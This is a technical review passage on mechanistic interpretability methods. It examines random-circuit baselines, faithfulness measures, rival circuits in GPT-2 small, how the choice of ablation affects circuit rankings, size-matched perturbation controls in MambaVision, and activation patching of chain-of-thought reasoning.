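*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, July 2026) reported the widest margins over random circuits. Its prompts were sentence openings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for something inanimate, such as "storm". The researchers scored each model by its average logit across several hundred nouns for people, minus its average across several hundred inanimate nouns.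 They used EAP-IG to rank the edges and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other three models. Where possible, they matched the random circuits to the real ones by layer and type of edge as well as by size.

| Model | Circuit's faithfulness | Lead over random circuits | Full model without the top 20 edges | Full model without the most damaging random 20 |
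|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 87.6 points | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 93.5 points | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 87.9 points | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.86 | 85.6 points | 0.02 | 0.75 |

The random circuits had faithfulness scores between −0.01 and 0, calculated by subtracting each discovered circuit's lead over them from its own faithfulness. They recovered essentially nothing, even with about a tenth of the model's edges.

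The last two columns of the table come from a stricter knockout test. Punzo and colleagues first removed the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model, which destroyed the behaviour. They then separately removed 100 random sets of 20 edges, drawn from those ranked 21st to 200th, and the table reports the result for the most damaging set. Although the method had also rated these edges as important, no random set reduced the model's faithfulness by more than about a quarter. The researchers also removed blocks of 20 consecutively ranked edges from the same range. Some blocks did more damage than any random set, but even the worst, in Qwen 3 4B, left a faithfulness of 0.58.

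This is good evidence that the top 20 edges matter for the task, but they need not be specific to animacy. Each pair of sentences differs only in its verb, so the test would pick out any edge that carries information about the verb, whatever the model uses it for. One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input to the first MLP, and that edge could well serve many other tasks. The circuits also failed to generalise when the researchers switched to different sentences and used names as the possible answers. The full models were then right 84% to 94% of the time, while the circuits were right 5% to 52% of the time.

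In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied a more practical task, answering questions from a passage. They altered facts in the passages, for example by moving the Space Needle from Seattle to New York, so that the model could not answer from memory. With a random circuit, the probability of the right answer was 0.045 in Vicuna, 0.081 in Llama-3-8B and 0.07 in Phi-3.

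These figures show that a random circuit is not sufficient. The main evidence for the discovered circuit was about necessity. Replacing the activations of about ten of its heads with those from a corrupted passage reduced the answer's probability to below 0.05. The two results come from different experiments, so they can't be used to measure how much better the discovered circuit is. Basu and colleagues did make a direct comparison on three standard question-answering datasets, where they removed the connections of either the discovered circuit or a random one. Removing the discovered circuit's connections lowered accuracy more.

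### When random circuits score above zero

In the animacy study a useless circuit scores about zero, but this depends on the measure. Wu and Barez look for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, where ordinary faithfulness often falls far outside the range from 0 to 1. They replace it with normalised deviation faithfulness:

NDF = 1 − min( |m(N) − m(C)| / |m(N) − m(∅)|, 1 )

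The symbols mean the same as in the faithfulness formula, except that m(∅) is now the model's score on a corrupted version of the question. A circuit that matches the full model has an NDF of 1. Scoring too high lowers NDF as much as scoring too low by the same amount, and the minimum is 0. NDF is 0 for the marketing question on which ordinary faithfulness was 2.15.

NDF has a minimum of zero, so bad results can't cancel out lucky ones, and random circuits average above zero even if they do nothing useful. Suppose that ordinary faithfulness for random circuits is normally distributed across questions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. NDF turns all the negative values into zeros and keeps nearly all the positive ones, so the average rises to about 0.10. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is about 0.19, so an NDF of 0.2 may be no better than chance.

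Selecting the best of several circuits raises the random baseline further. Wu and Barez's search for 5,000-edge circuits produces ten circuits per question, one from the original wording and nine from paraphrases, and keeps the one with the highest NDF on the original. The selected circuits averaged about 0.6, and the fair comparison is with the best of ten random circuits. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.25, picking the best of ten would raise the random average from 0.10 to about 0.38.

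Some evidence suggests that the search does more than find circuits that score well by chance. For one IOI sentence, Wu and Barez compared the circuits from the original wording and its paraphrases with a circuit for the task as a whole. Each circuit had 500 edges, and all of them shared 66. Two random sets of 500 edges from GPT-2 small would share about eight on average, and three or more sets would share almost none. However, all of these circuits came from the same scoring method, so the overlap could reflect a repeated error in that method.

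The random circuits in the MIB benchmark have an average distance of 0.75, and a circuit that recovered none of the behaviour would have a distance of 1. This average does not show that small random circuits recover a quarter of the behaviour, because it covers circuits of many sizes, up to the whole model. At that size a random circuit includes every component, so it matches the model perfectly.

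### Which random circuits are hardest to beat

These studies sample random circuits in different ways, and none compares sampling schemes on the same circuit in a test of sufficiency. The schemes can therefore be ranked only by what each allows a random circuit to keep.

Random subgraphs with uniformly drawn edges should be the easiest baseline to beat, at least for small circuits. Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, about 96% lead into attention heads, 3% into MLPs and 0.5% into the output. If a researcher draws 162 edges, or 0.5% of the total, there is a 46% chance that none of them leads into the output, in which case the circuit can't affect the answer. A set of this size contains on average 0.04 complete routes from input to output. At 5% of the edges the average is about 20,000, so disconnection is no longer the main problem. But most of these routes are long, and the components along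 them still receive nearly all their input from the corrupted sentence.

Shi and colleagues build random circuits from complete paths, which removes this handicap and should make the test harder. Punzo and colleagues instead match the real circuit's layers and edge types. This corrects a different handicap, because the most important components in their animacy circuits are mostly MLPs, and a uniform draw would contain few edges into MLPs. A matched set can still be disconnected, however. Among random circuits drawn without any knowledge of the task, the hardest to beat would probably be complete paths that also match the real circuit's layers and edge types.

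For knockouts, whether the random edges are connected matters much less, because most of the model stays in place. The main consideration is whether the random set can include edges that the task needs. The docstring circuit passed when the random edges came from outside it and failed when they came from the whole model. Drawing from the edges ranked just below the top ones probably makes the test harder still, but it also changes what the test measures, because a circuit that passes is better than other edges that seemed important, not just better than chance.

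A researcher could also choose the components with the largest weights as a baseline. This gives one subgraph to compare against instead of a distribution, so it can't produce a p-value, but it does show whether a discovery method is better than a simple rule that ignores the task.

How researchers run a random circuit can matter as much as how they draw it. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It would probably help random circuits even more. In the largest Pythia model, about 2,100 randomly drawn edges, or 2.6% of the total, would start from nearly nine-tenths of the heads and MLPs. Keeping all the outgoing edges of those components would leave most of the model running, whichever edges the researcher had drawn.

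## Circuits that beat random subgraphs but are not unique

Many different circuits in a model can each beat every random subgraph of their size. Drawing more random subgraphs is unlikely to reveal another large circuit. If a model had a second circuit of 1,158 edges, a random subgraph containing 90% of the model's edges would include the whole circuit about once in 10^53 draws. Finding it therefore takes a deliberate search.

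### Searching for a rival

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran such a search on GPT-2 small. They built on DiscoGP, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a mask that sets which edges to keep. Each edge e has a trainable number l_e. At every training step, the method adds random noise to l_e and keeps the edge if the total is positive. Otherwise, it sets the edge's value to zero. This yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so the method updates l_e with the gradient of a smooth version of it.

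Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The fidelity loss is low when the kept edges give the right answer. The sparsity loss is the average of σ(l_e) over all edges, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so minimizing this loss favors dropping edges. The completeness loss is low when the edges outside the circuit fail at the task. Chen and colleagues added the overlap loss, which sums σ(l_e) over the edges of circuits already found and divides by the total number of edges. Keeping an edge from an earlier circuit therefore adds a larger penalty than keeping a new one.

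For IOI, the search produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both favoured the correct name in every sentence, but they shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of the 2,351 in their union. On eight other tasks, most of them about grammar, the paired circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% as close to the overlap expected by chance. Their figures imply that the model has about 32,500 edges, in line with the count of 32,491 given earlier. Two random sets of these sizes would share on average

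1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges

which is 1.9% of their union. The standard deviation is about 6.5 edges, so 96 is twice the expected number and more than seven standard deviations above it.

The same calculation applies to the paper's longer experiment, which had 20 runs of the IOI search with the overlap penalty and 20 without it.

| Circuits compared | Edges shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
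| The pair with 1,158 and 1,289 edges | 96 | 46 |
| First two of the 20 runs with the penalty | 213 | 27 |
| First two of the 20 runs without it | 292 | 27 |
| All 20 runs with the penalty | 11 | less than 10^−26 |

Without the penalty, two runs shared about eleven times as many edges as random sets would. Even with it, the first two runs shared eight times as many, so the 4.1% pair is unusually dissimilar. The searches clearly select some edges more often than others, since the 20 circuits together covered 7,382 edges, while 20 random sets of this size would cover about 14,300. Chen and colleagues emphasise that only 11 edges survived in all 20 circuits and conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core, though 20 random sets would have no edge in common.

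This excess overlap doesn't prove that the circuits share a mechanism, because uniform random draws are a weak baseline here too. Any two working circuits must connect the input to the output, and they may both need many edges in the same layers, which would raise their overlap even if they worked differently.

The two circuits also overlap more in their nodes than in their edges. One uses 67.7% of the model's nodes and the other 73.0%, and the nodes they share make up 64.2% of those used by either, compared with 54% expected by chance. A head sends the same output along all its outgoing edges, so two circuits can share few edges while relying on the same heads for the same signals.

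### Three edges that solve the task

The 11 edges common to all the circuits were still more than 90% accurate by themselves. Chen and colleagues searched these for the smallest set that worked and found three edges that form a single chain from the input to the first MLP, to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output. This chain alone chose the correct name 86.7% of the time.

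The researchers then removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so they concluded that no edge is indispensable. But removing any two cut accuracy to between 31% and 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Removing two of 32,491 edges therefore made the model usually choose the wrong name, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no part of the model is special for this task. Cutting a chain once should also disable it as completely as cutting it twice, so something besides the chain must be involved, but the paper doesn't explain what.

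Further searches that excluded all three edges found no circuit for IOI with more than 80% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then split the task by the order of the names and found sparse, working circuits without the three edges. But splitting the task also makes it easier, because the answer is always the first name in sentences like the "Mary and John" example and always the second in the other half of the data. A circuit for one half could copy the name from a fixed position without detecting which name is repeated.

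### Does the mask select a mechanism or build one?

Chen and colleagues argue that their rival circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup heads described earlier, which take over only after damage. Their results give some reason to doubt this. The edges outside the first circuit include 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet the model was only 46.2% accurate when it used those outside edges alone. If the second circuit performed the task independently, the model should have kept most of its performance. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when most of the model around it has been set to zero.

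Zero ablation may have created the mechanism in the three-edge circuit. An attention head's query and key inputs determine which positions it attends to, and its value input determines what it copies from them. The chain supplies only the value input, so the head should attend to all positions equally. Wang and colleagues had classed this head among those that push against the correct answer, because it lowers the score of whichever name it attends to. In the intact model it attends mainly to "Mary", the correct answer. If it attends equally everywhere, it should lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once, and so favour the correct answer. This explanation is untested.

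Masking can give a network an ability it did not have before. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes earlier work that reached 65.4% accuracy on a ten-class task by choosing which weights to keep in an untrained image classifier, without changing any of them. *Break It Down* (2023) therefore repeats its mask training on randomly initialised models as a control. Chen and colleagues do not report this control for GPT-2, so we don't know how much of their circuits' accuracy depends on what the model had learned.

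Their comparisons with other methods do suggest that stricter conditions leave less room for alternative circuits. They ran ACDC several times on IOI, changing only the order in which it processed the heads within each layer. With resample ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 29% of the edges found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 4% of edges were shared in this way. They also tried Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask. When the IOI circuits only had to favour the right answer, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every word, the lowest overlap was 34%, so repeated searches still found noticeably different circuits.

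### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that rival circuits should exist. They treat the model's output as a sum of separate contributions from its edges, which is a linear approximation, and they leave out the normalisation layers. They also assume that on every prompt the full model's top answer scores higher than all others by at least a margin γ.

If there are more possible edge sets than distinguishable outputs, at least two sets must produce nearly the same output. If the excess is large enough, two sets with nearly the same output must also have few edges in common. A circuit that changes every score by less than γ/2 keeps the same top answer, so two such circuits would both give the same top answer as the full model.

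However, the counting argument shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and they could be similar because both fail in the same way. The proof that both work assumes that their outputs are close to the full model's, which is much of what had to be proved.

The counting argument also stops working after a few prompts for a model of this size. The proof has one edge per head or MLP, which gives 12 × 13 = 156 edges for GPT-2 small and fewer than 10^47 possible sets of edges. If we describe the output on each prompt by a single number and distinguish 100 values of it, 24 prompts give 10^48 possible outputs. This is more than the number of sets, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. The evidence for rival circuits is therefore mainly experimental.

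### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

If a model has several candidate circuits, researchers usually prefer the most faithful one, but the ranking can depend on how they ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that define an ablation and found that seven earlier studies each made a different combination of them.

They also found that the IOI circuit scored lower when they ablated at every position in the sentence instead of only at the positions outside the circuit's definition. It scored higher for one order of the names than for the other. It also scored substantially higher when they averaged the percentage recovered on each sentence instead of averaging the logit differences first. Scores varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be near 100% even when the circuit behaves quite differently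 from the model on many sentences.

The choice of ablation can also make a good search method look bad. Three discovery algorithms had failed to recover the full circuits of two compiled transformers, but the algorithms used resample ablation, while the circuits taken as correct assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits using resample ablation and had every algorithm search over edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

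### Choosing the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the worse of two equal-sized circuits scores higher on faithfulness. Four of its reference circuits came from published analyses of trained models: IOI (963 edges), greater-than (235), docstring (24) and a circuit of eight heads that completes acronyms. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to have known mechanisms. InterpBench specifies which components matter, so the researchers kept every outgoing edge of those components, which expanded one circuit from 30 listed edges to 587.

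They scored each circuit in two ways, both with resample ablation. Faithfulness measured how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. Held-out performance was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, except that for greater-than, any valid year counted as correct. A pair of circuits is misranked when the one with higher faithfulness has lower held-out performance.

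The researchers first made rival circuits by swapping some of each reference circuit's edges or heads for others from outside it. The published IOI circuit matched the model on 99% of held-out prompts. The average match fell to 94.7% with 5% of the circuit's edges swapped, 66.2% with 20% swapped, and 47.7% with 75% swapped. A circuit with 48 wrong edges would therefore probably still beat ordinary random subgraphs easily. In one InterpBench model, circuits with 75% of their edges swapped still averaged 90%, so a score of 90% there is weak evidence that a circuit is right.

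Among these edited circuits, faithfulness measured with resample ablation misranked 4% to 8% of pairs in the four tasks from trained models. On the greater-than task, switching to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is no better than chance.

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that discovery methods had produced. The table gives results for the four tasks from trained models. EAP is a simpler version of EAP-IG, and Edge-SP trains a mask. The loss is how much held-out performance drops on average when one chooses the more faithful circuit, counting only misranked pairs.

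| Method | Misranked, resample ablation | Loss in points | Misranked, zero ablation | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The loss of 11.75 points is much larger than any other in the table. With resample ablation, the average losses are at most two points, so many of the misranked pairs were close to ties. The zero-ablation columns are also harder to interpret, because they compare a score from one ablation with held-out performance under another. Some of the disagreement in those columns comes from the difference between the two ablations, and neither ablation is clearly the right one. The misrankings under resample ablation avoid this problem, but they still compare two different measures, closeness of probabilities and agreement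 of answers.

Geng and colleagues suggest that circuits are misranked because ablation gives their components unfamiliar inputs, which disrupt some circuits more than others. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals on edges outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used to find the repair and on held-out ones. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, but for 60 pairs restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. The restored signals may supply information that a circuit could not have computed, so the repairs show that the surrounding signals affect the ranking but do not show which circuit is the real mechanism.

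### Circuits that fail on other versions of the task

Different circuits can also appear because the model handles different examples in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

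Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Some of the failures were large. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then names the object in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

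These failures happened even though the circuits overlapped heavily, so overlap is evidently a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.03. The pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Conversely, Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits did the same task with an overlap of only 0.04.

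A single faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms, which a researcher could not tell from its faithfulness alone. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of these separate circuits.

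### Different edges, same mechanism

A circuit's success is still meaningful when other circuits can perform the same task, because intervening on it can still affect the model's computation. Chen and colleagues say that the circuits they found are meaningful and causally relevant, and object only to calling any of them the mechanism for a task.

A circuit can outperform almost all random subgraphs of its size even if an enormous number of other circuits do the task equally well. GPT-2 small has about 10^2,169 possible sets of 1,158 edges. Even if 10^1,000 of them could do the task, the probability of drawing one at random would be about 10^−1,169.

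Many of these equally good circuits may be versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the 75 copying circuits differed depending on how common the words in the prompts were, and repeated searches with the same kind of words also gave different edges. But edges found with one kind of word generally helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between common and rare words and found them interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests separated the two mechanisms.

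The circuit found for a task can depend heavily on the discovery method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two methods to the same tasks and models. Circuits found by different methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by EAP-IG for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If each circuit were a random tenth of the components, the overlap would be about 0.05, so both averages are above chance. Still, knowing which method produced a circuit would help predict its components more than knowing its task.

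*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This is less strict than Chen and colleagues' requirement that an edge appear in all 20 runs. If each of 20 independent runs has a 95% chance of finding an edge, the edge has only a 36% chance of appearing in all of them, but it is almost certain to appear in more than half.

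## Ablating and patching components against matched random controls

Many causal claims are about a few attention heads or layers rather than a whole circuit. To test such a claim, researchers remove or overwrite those components while the rest of the model keeps running. They then compare the result with what happens when they do the same to other components, or when they apply an equally large disturbance in the same place.

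### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang, whose random sets of five heads appeared earlier, ran a small but well-controlled test on GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts and used half of them to rank all 144 heads by how much zeroing each one hurt performance. The top five were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11.

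Huang kept the other half of the prompts for testing. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so chance had little effect on the selection.

The table gives the average loss in the log-probability of the correct word on the held-out prompts, in nats (units of natural logarithm).

| Heads removed, one at a time | Average loss (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | |
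| 1,000 random sets of five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| 1,000 layer-matched sets of five | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

Each layer-matched set contained three of the other nine heads in layer 0 and one other head from each of layers 1 and 11. The selected heads had a larger effect than every set of either kind, so p = 0.001 in both comparisons. Layer matching made the test harder. Without the contribution of the selected heads themselves, the random average would be only about 0.015, so ablating other heads in these layers does roughly three times as much harm as ablating a typical head.

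Huang then checked whether the five heads matter for copying in particular. Huang used addition as the control task, with questions like "Q: 7+5=", and measured specificity as the loss on copying minus the loss on addition. This was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and averaged 0.011 for random sets, with p = 0.078. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274.

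These figures imply that removing one of the selected heads also reduced performance on addition by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds of the reduction on copying. The heads matter to GPT-2 small, but much of their importance may be unrelated to copying. The result was different in DistilGPT2, a smaller model in the same family. For its five selected heads, removal reduced performance on copying by 0.586 nats, and 0.492 of that remained after subtracting the reduction on addition (p = 0.001).

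Addition is an awkward control task, however, because GPT-2 small answered none of the questions correctly. Removing a head can't damage a skill the model lacks, so the loss on addition presumably reflects something more general, such as predicting that a number comes next. A task the model performs well would make a better comparison. Huang tried no other control task and ablated heads only by zeroing them.

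### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang began the project by checking existing code for ablating heads and found that it didn't ablate them. In each layer of GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by an output matrix, which mixes the heads together, and adds the result to the residual stream. The code zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the multiplication, when each number already contained contributions from every head.

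For example, suppose a layer has two heads, A and B, which output the numbers 3 and 5, and the output matrix returns their sum and difference, (8, −2). Removing head A properly means setting its 3 to zero before the multiplication, which gives (5, −5). Zeroing the first number after the multiplication gives (0, −2), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Across the 144 heads, the effects measured in these two ways had a correlation of 0.057. The faulty method also picked five heads, none of which the other method picked. Five heads chosen at random would also have no overlap with the other method's five 84% of the time.

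A comparison with random heads might not have exposed the mistake. The same code would have zeroed the wrong numbers for the random heads too, and the five most damaging blocks could easily do more damage than random blocks on held-out prompts. Huang instead wrote automatic tests to confirm that the corrected code zeroes only the chosen head's 64 numbers and that the model's output returns to normal afterwards.

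### When accuracy can't move

GPT-2 small was right on 99.5% of the copying prompts and 0% of the addition questions. Accuracy on the addition questions can't fall any further, whatever a researcher removes. Accuracy on the copying prompts falls only if the damage is large enough to make another word the most likely. The correct word's log-probability averaged −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 0.44. Losing 0.412 nats lowers this to 0.29, which may still be higher than any other word's probability, in which case accuracy would stay the same even though the head had a large effect. The same limits apply to random controls, so a researcher who measures only accuracy could find no difference between important heads and random ones.

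### A disturbance of the same size

Neither of Huang's controls accounts for differences in output size between the random heads and the selected ones. Zeroing a head with a large output causes a large change, and any change of that size might disrupt later layers. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for this possibility in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which carry information from one image patch to the next in a running state.

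Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with its average x̄. This is the same as adding a perturbation Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. For example, a perturbation of (3, 0, −1) might become (0, −1, 3), which has the same length and enters at the same point but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. Kousar and Zia used ten shuffles per block, each fixed across all images. They define the content effect of a block as

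C = accuracy with the shuffled perturbation − accuracy with the real ablation

in percentage points. A positive C means that losing the block's actual output does more harm than a shuffled change of the same size.

They tested the 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, the smallest of three versions, on 50,000 images. Removing a single block lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 points, and the shuffled perturbations lowered it by almost as much. Averaged over the blocks, C was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. After the pilot but before the main runs, the researchers had decided to treat anything within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent to no effect. The block whose removal lowered accuracy most, by 1.13 points, would rank as the most important in a standard analysis, but its shuffled perturbation, which carries none of the block's content, lowered accuracy by 1.29 points.

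The damage seems to depend largely on where a disturbance enters. For perturbations about 0.19 times the length of the residual stream, removing one of the attention blocks caused a drop of 0.58 points, while removing one of the Mamba blocks caused a drop of 0.08. Within each stage of MambaVision, all the Mamba blocks come before all the attention blocks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a block's type from the effect of its position.

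### Checking that the control can detect content

Kousar and Zia ran the same test on Swin-T and DeiT-Small, two classifiers with attention but no Mamba blocks, to check whether the control's effect ever differed from that of the real ablation. If it never did, the control would be useless.

| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Highest C | Lowest C | Content share R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
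| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | +0.19 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | +0.25 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.13 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +1.01 | −1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | +4.22 | −8.75 | 0.91 |

Content made a clear difference in both of these models. Removing DeiT-Small's second layer caused a 9.7-point drop, compared with 5.4 for the shuffled version. But individual effects went in both directions and partly cancelled, so Swin-T's average C was only +0.07. A narrow interval around zero for the average therefore doesn't show that each block's effect is close to zero. The evidence for MambaVision-T is stronger because its individual effects are small too, and only one of the 12 remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

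Small content effects are to be expected, however, if the blocks do little damage in the first place. A block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore calculated a content share for each model:

R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

Here d is the damage from removing a block, v is the sampling variance of its C, and the sums run over all blocks. R is near 0 if shuffled perturbations reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. Subtracting v keeps noise from counting as content. MambaVision-T and Swin-T have similar values of R, so MambaVision-T's blocks are unusual mainly in how little damage their removal does.

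Most of DeiT-Small's share of 0.91 comes from the first layer, where the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled perturbation a drop of 10.1. Shuffling can move large values into channels that normally carry small ones, which may disrupt the network more than removing the layer's output. Without this layer, the published figures give an R of about 0.46. To check for the same problem in MambaVision, Kousar and Zia used a second control that keeps every value in its own channel and flips about half of the signs. The average C was again close to zero, at −0.005.

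A single random draw can also mislead. The first block of Swin-T had a C of +1.65 with one shuffle but only +0.32 with ten.

The results also depend on the images. On images with added noise, removing the first Mamba block of MambaVision-T reduced performance by 4.07 points more than its shuffled control did. For the most damaging attention block, the control reduced performance by 4.02 points more than removal did. The close match on clean images therefore doesn't show that these blocks' outputs never matter.

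The result also depends on the measure. The log-probability of the correct class, the kind of measure that Huang recommends, did differ between real and shuffled perturbations for almost every block, but the rank of the correct class among the 1,000 classes hardly differed. Kousar and Zia conclude that the blocks affect how confident the model is more than which classes it ranks highest. For one block, the real ablation was worse than the control by accuracy but better by log-probability. Log-probability can reveal effects that accuracy misses, but some of those effects are only changes in confidence.

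### Self-repair and removing components together

Testing one component at a time can also make components look less important than they are, because later components sometimes make up for the loss of an earlier one. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example.

In MambaVision-T, removing all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.58 points, 6.96 times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately. Removing all six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.90 points, 3.67 times the corresponding sum. Across the three versions of the model, the ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

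Such a ratio can arise even if nothing repairs the damage. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and each of six blocks contributes 1 to that lead. Removing any one block leaves the answer unchanged, while removing four makes it wrong, even though no block compensates for another. Random perturbations could also push a model past this threshold, so the group ablations need their own controls.

A group control must also preserve how the perturbations combine. Six perturbations of length 1 add up to length 6 if they all point the same way, but only to √6, or about 2.4, if they are perpendicular. Shuffling each block separately tends to make them perpendicular. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second version that applied the same shuffle to every block within a stage, which preserves the angles between the perturbations.

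| Blocks disturbed in MambaVision-T | Real ablation | Separate shuffles | Shared shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 points | 1.27 points | 1.80 points |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 points | 4.22 points | 7.81 points |

The real ablations still did much more damage. With shared shuffles, the group losses were 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of the separate losses across the three versions, well below the ratios for real ablations. So the groups carry information that the model needs, although tests of single blocks barely detected it. The experiment shows that the blocks can compensate for one another, but not whether later blocks change their output in response to the ablation or already contain the same information.

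The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks. Of 66 pairs, nine did significantly more damage together than separately, and all nine paired blocks of the same type. The researchers repeated the test on the four strongest pairs with a shared shuffle, and only one pair still stood out. With separate shuffles, all four would have looked specific to the blocks' content, because those controls had almost no interaction.

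### Patching in random activations

A researcher can also overwrite a component with random numbers instead of removing it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) used this control to study how written reasoning helps Qwen2.5-0.5B solve arithmetic word problems. The model solved 21 of 32 problems when a worked example prompted it to write out its steps, and 10 when the example gave only an answer.

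The researchers saved the output of every attention head at each token of the written reasoning. They copied these outputs, one at a time, into a run without the reasoning, at the point where the model gives its answer. Patching single heads had little effect, so they grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, chose the three best heads for each group, and patched all the chosen heads together. They measured the distance between the resulting predictions and those of the run with reasoning. A distance of 0 means the predictions are identical, and the maximum is 0.693.

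| Activations patched in | Average distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.387 |
| From reasoning about the same problem | 0.242 |
| From reasoning about a different problem | 0.259 |
| Random | 0.402 |

The random activations left the model slightly further away than no patch at all, even though the procedure allowed them to succeed by luck. The researchers generated one random activation per head, tested each separately, ranked the heads by the results, and patched the best ones together. This selection makes the control stricter, because the search for real activations also benefited from selection.

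However, the real search had more candidates, with one per head for each part-of-speech group, while the random search had only one per head. The researchers also didn't match the lengths of the random activations to those of the real ones. And they selected the heads for each problem using the same problem they then scored them on, so none of these averages come from held-out data.

Activations from a different problem are a more informative control, because they look like normal activations but lack the right numbers. They achieved 88% of the reduction in distance. On a second measure, the correct answer's margin over the strongest alternative, they recovered 9.6% of the gap between the two runs, compared with 17.8% for activations from the right problem. Much of what the patch transfers therefore seems to be general, perhaps an expectation about what kind of answer comes next, rather than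 the solution.

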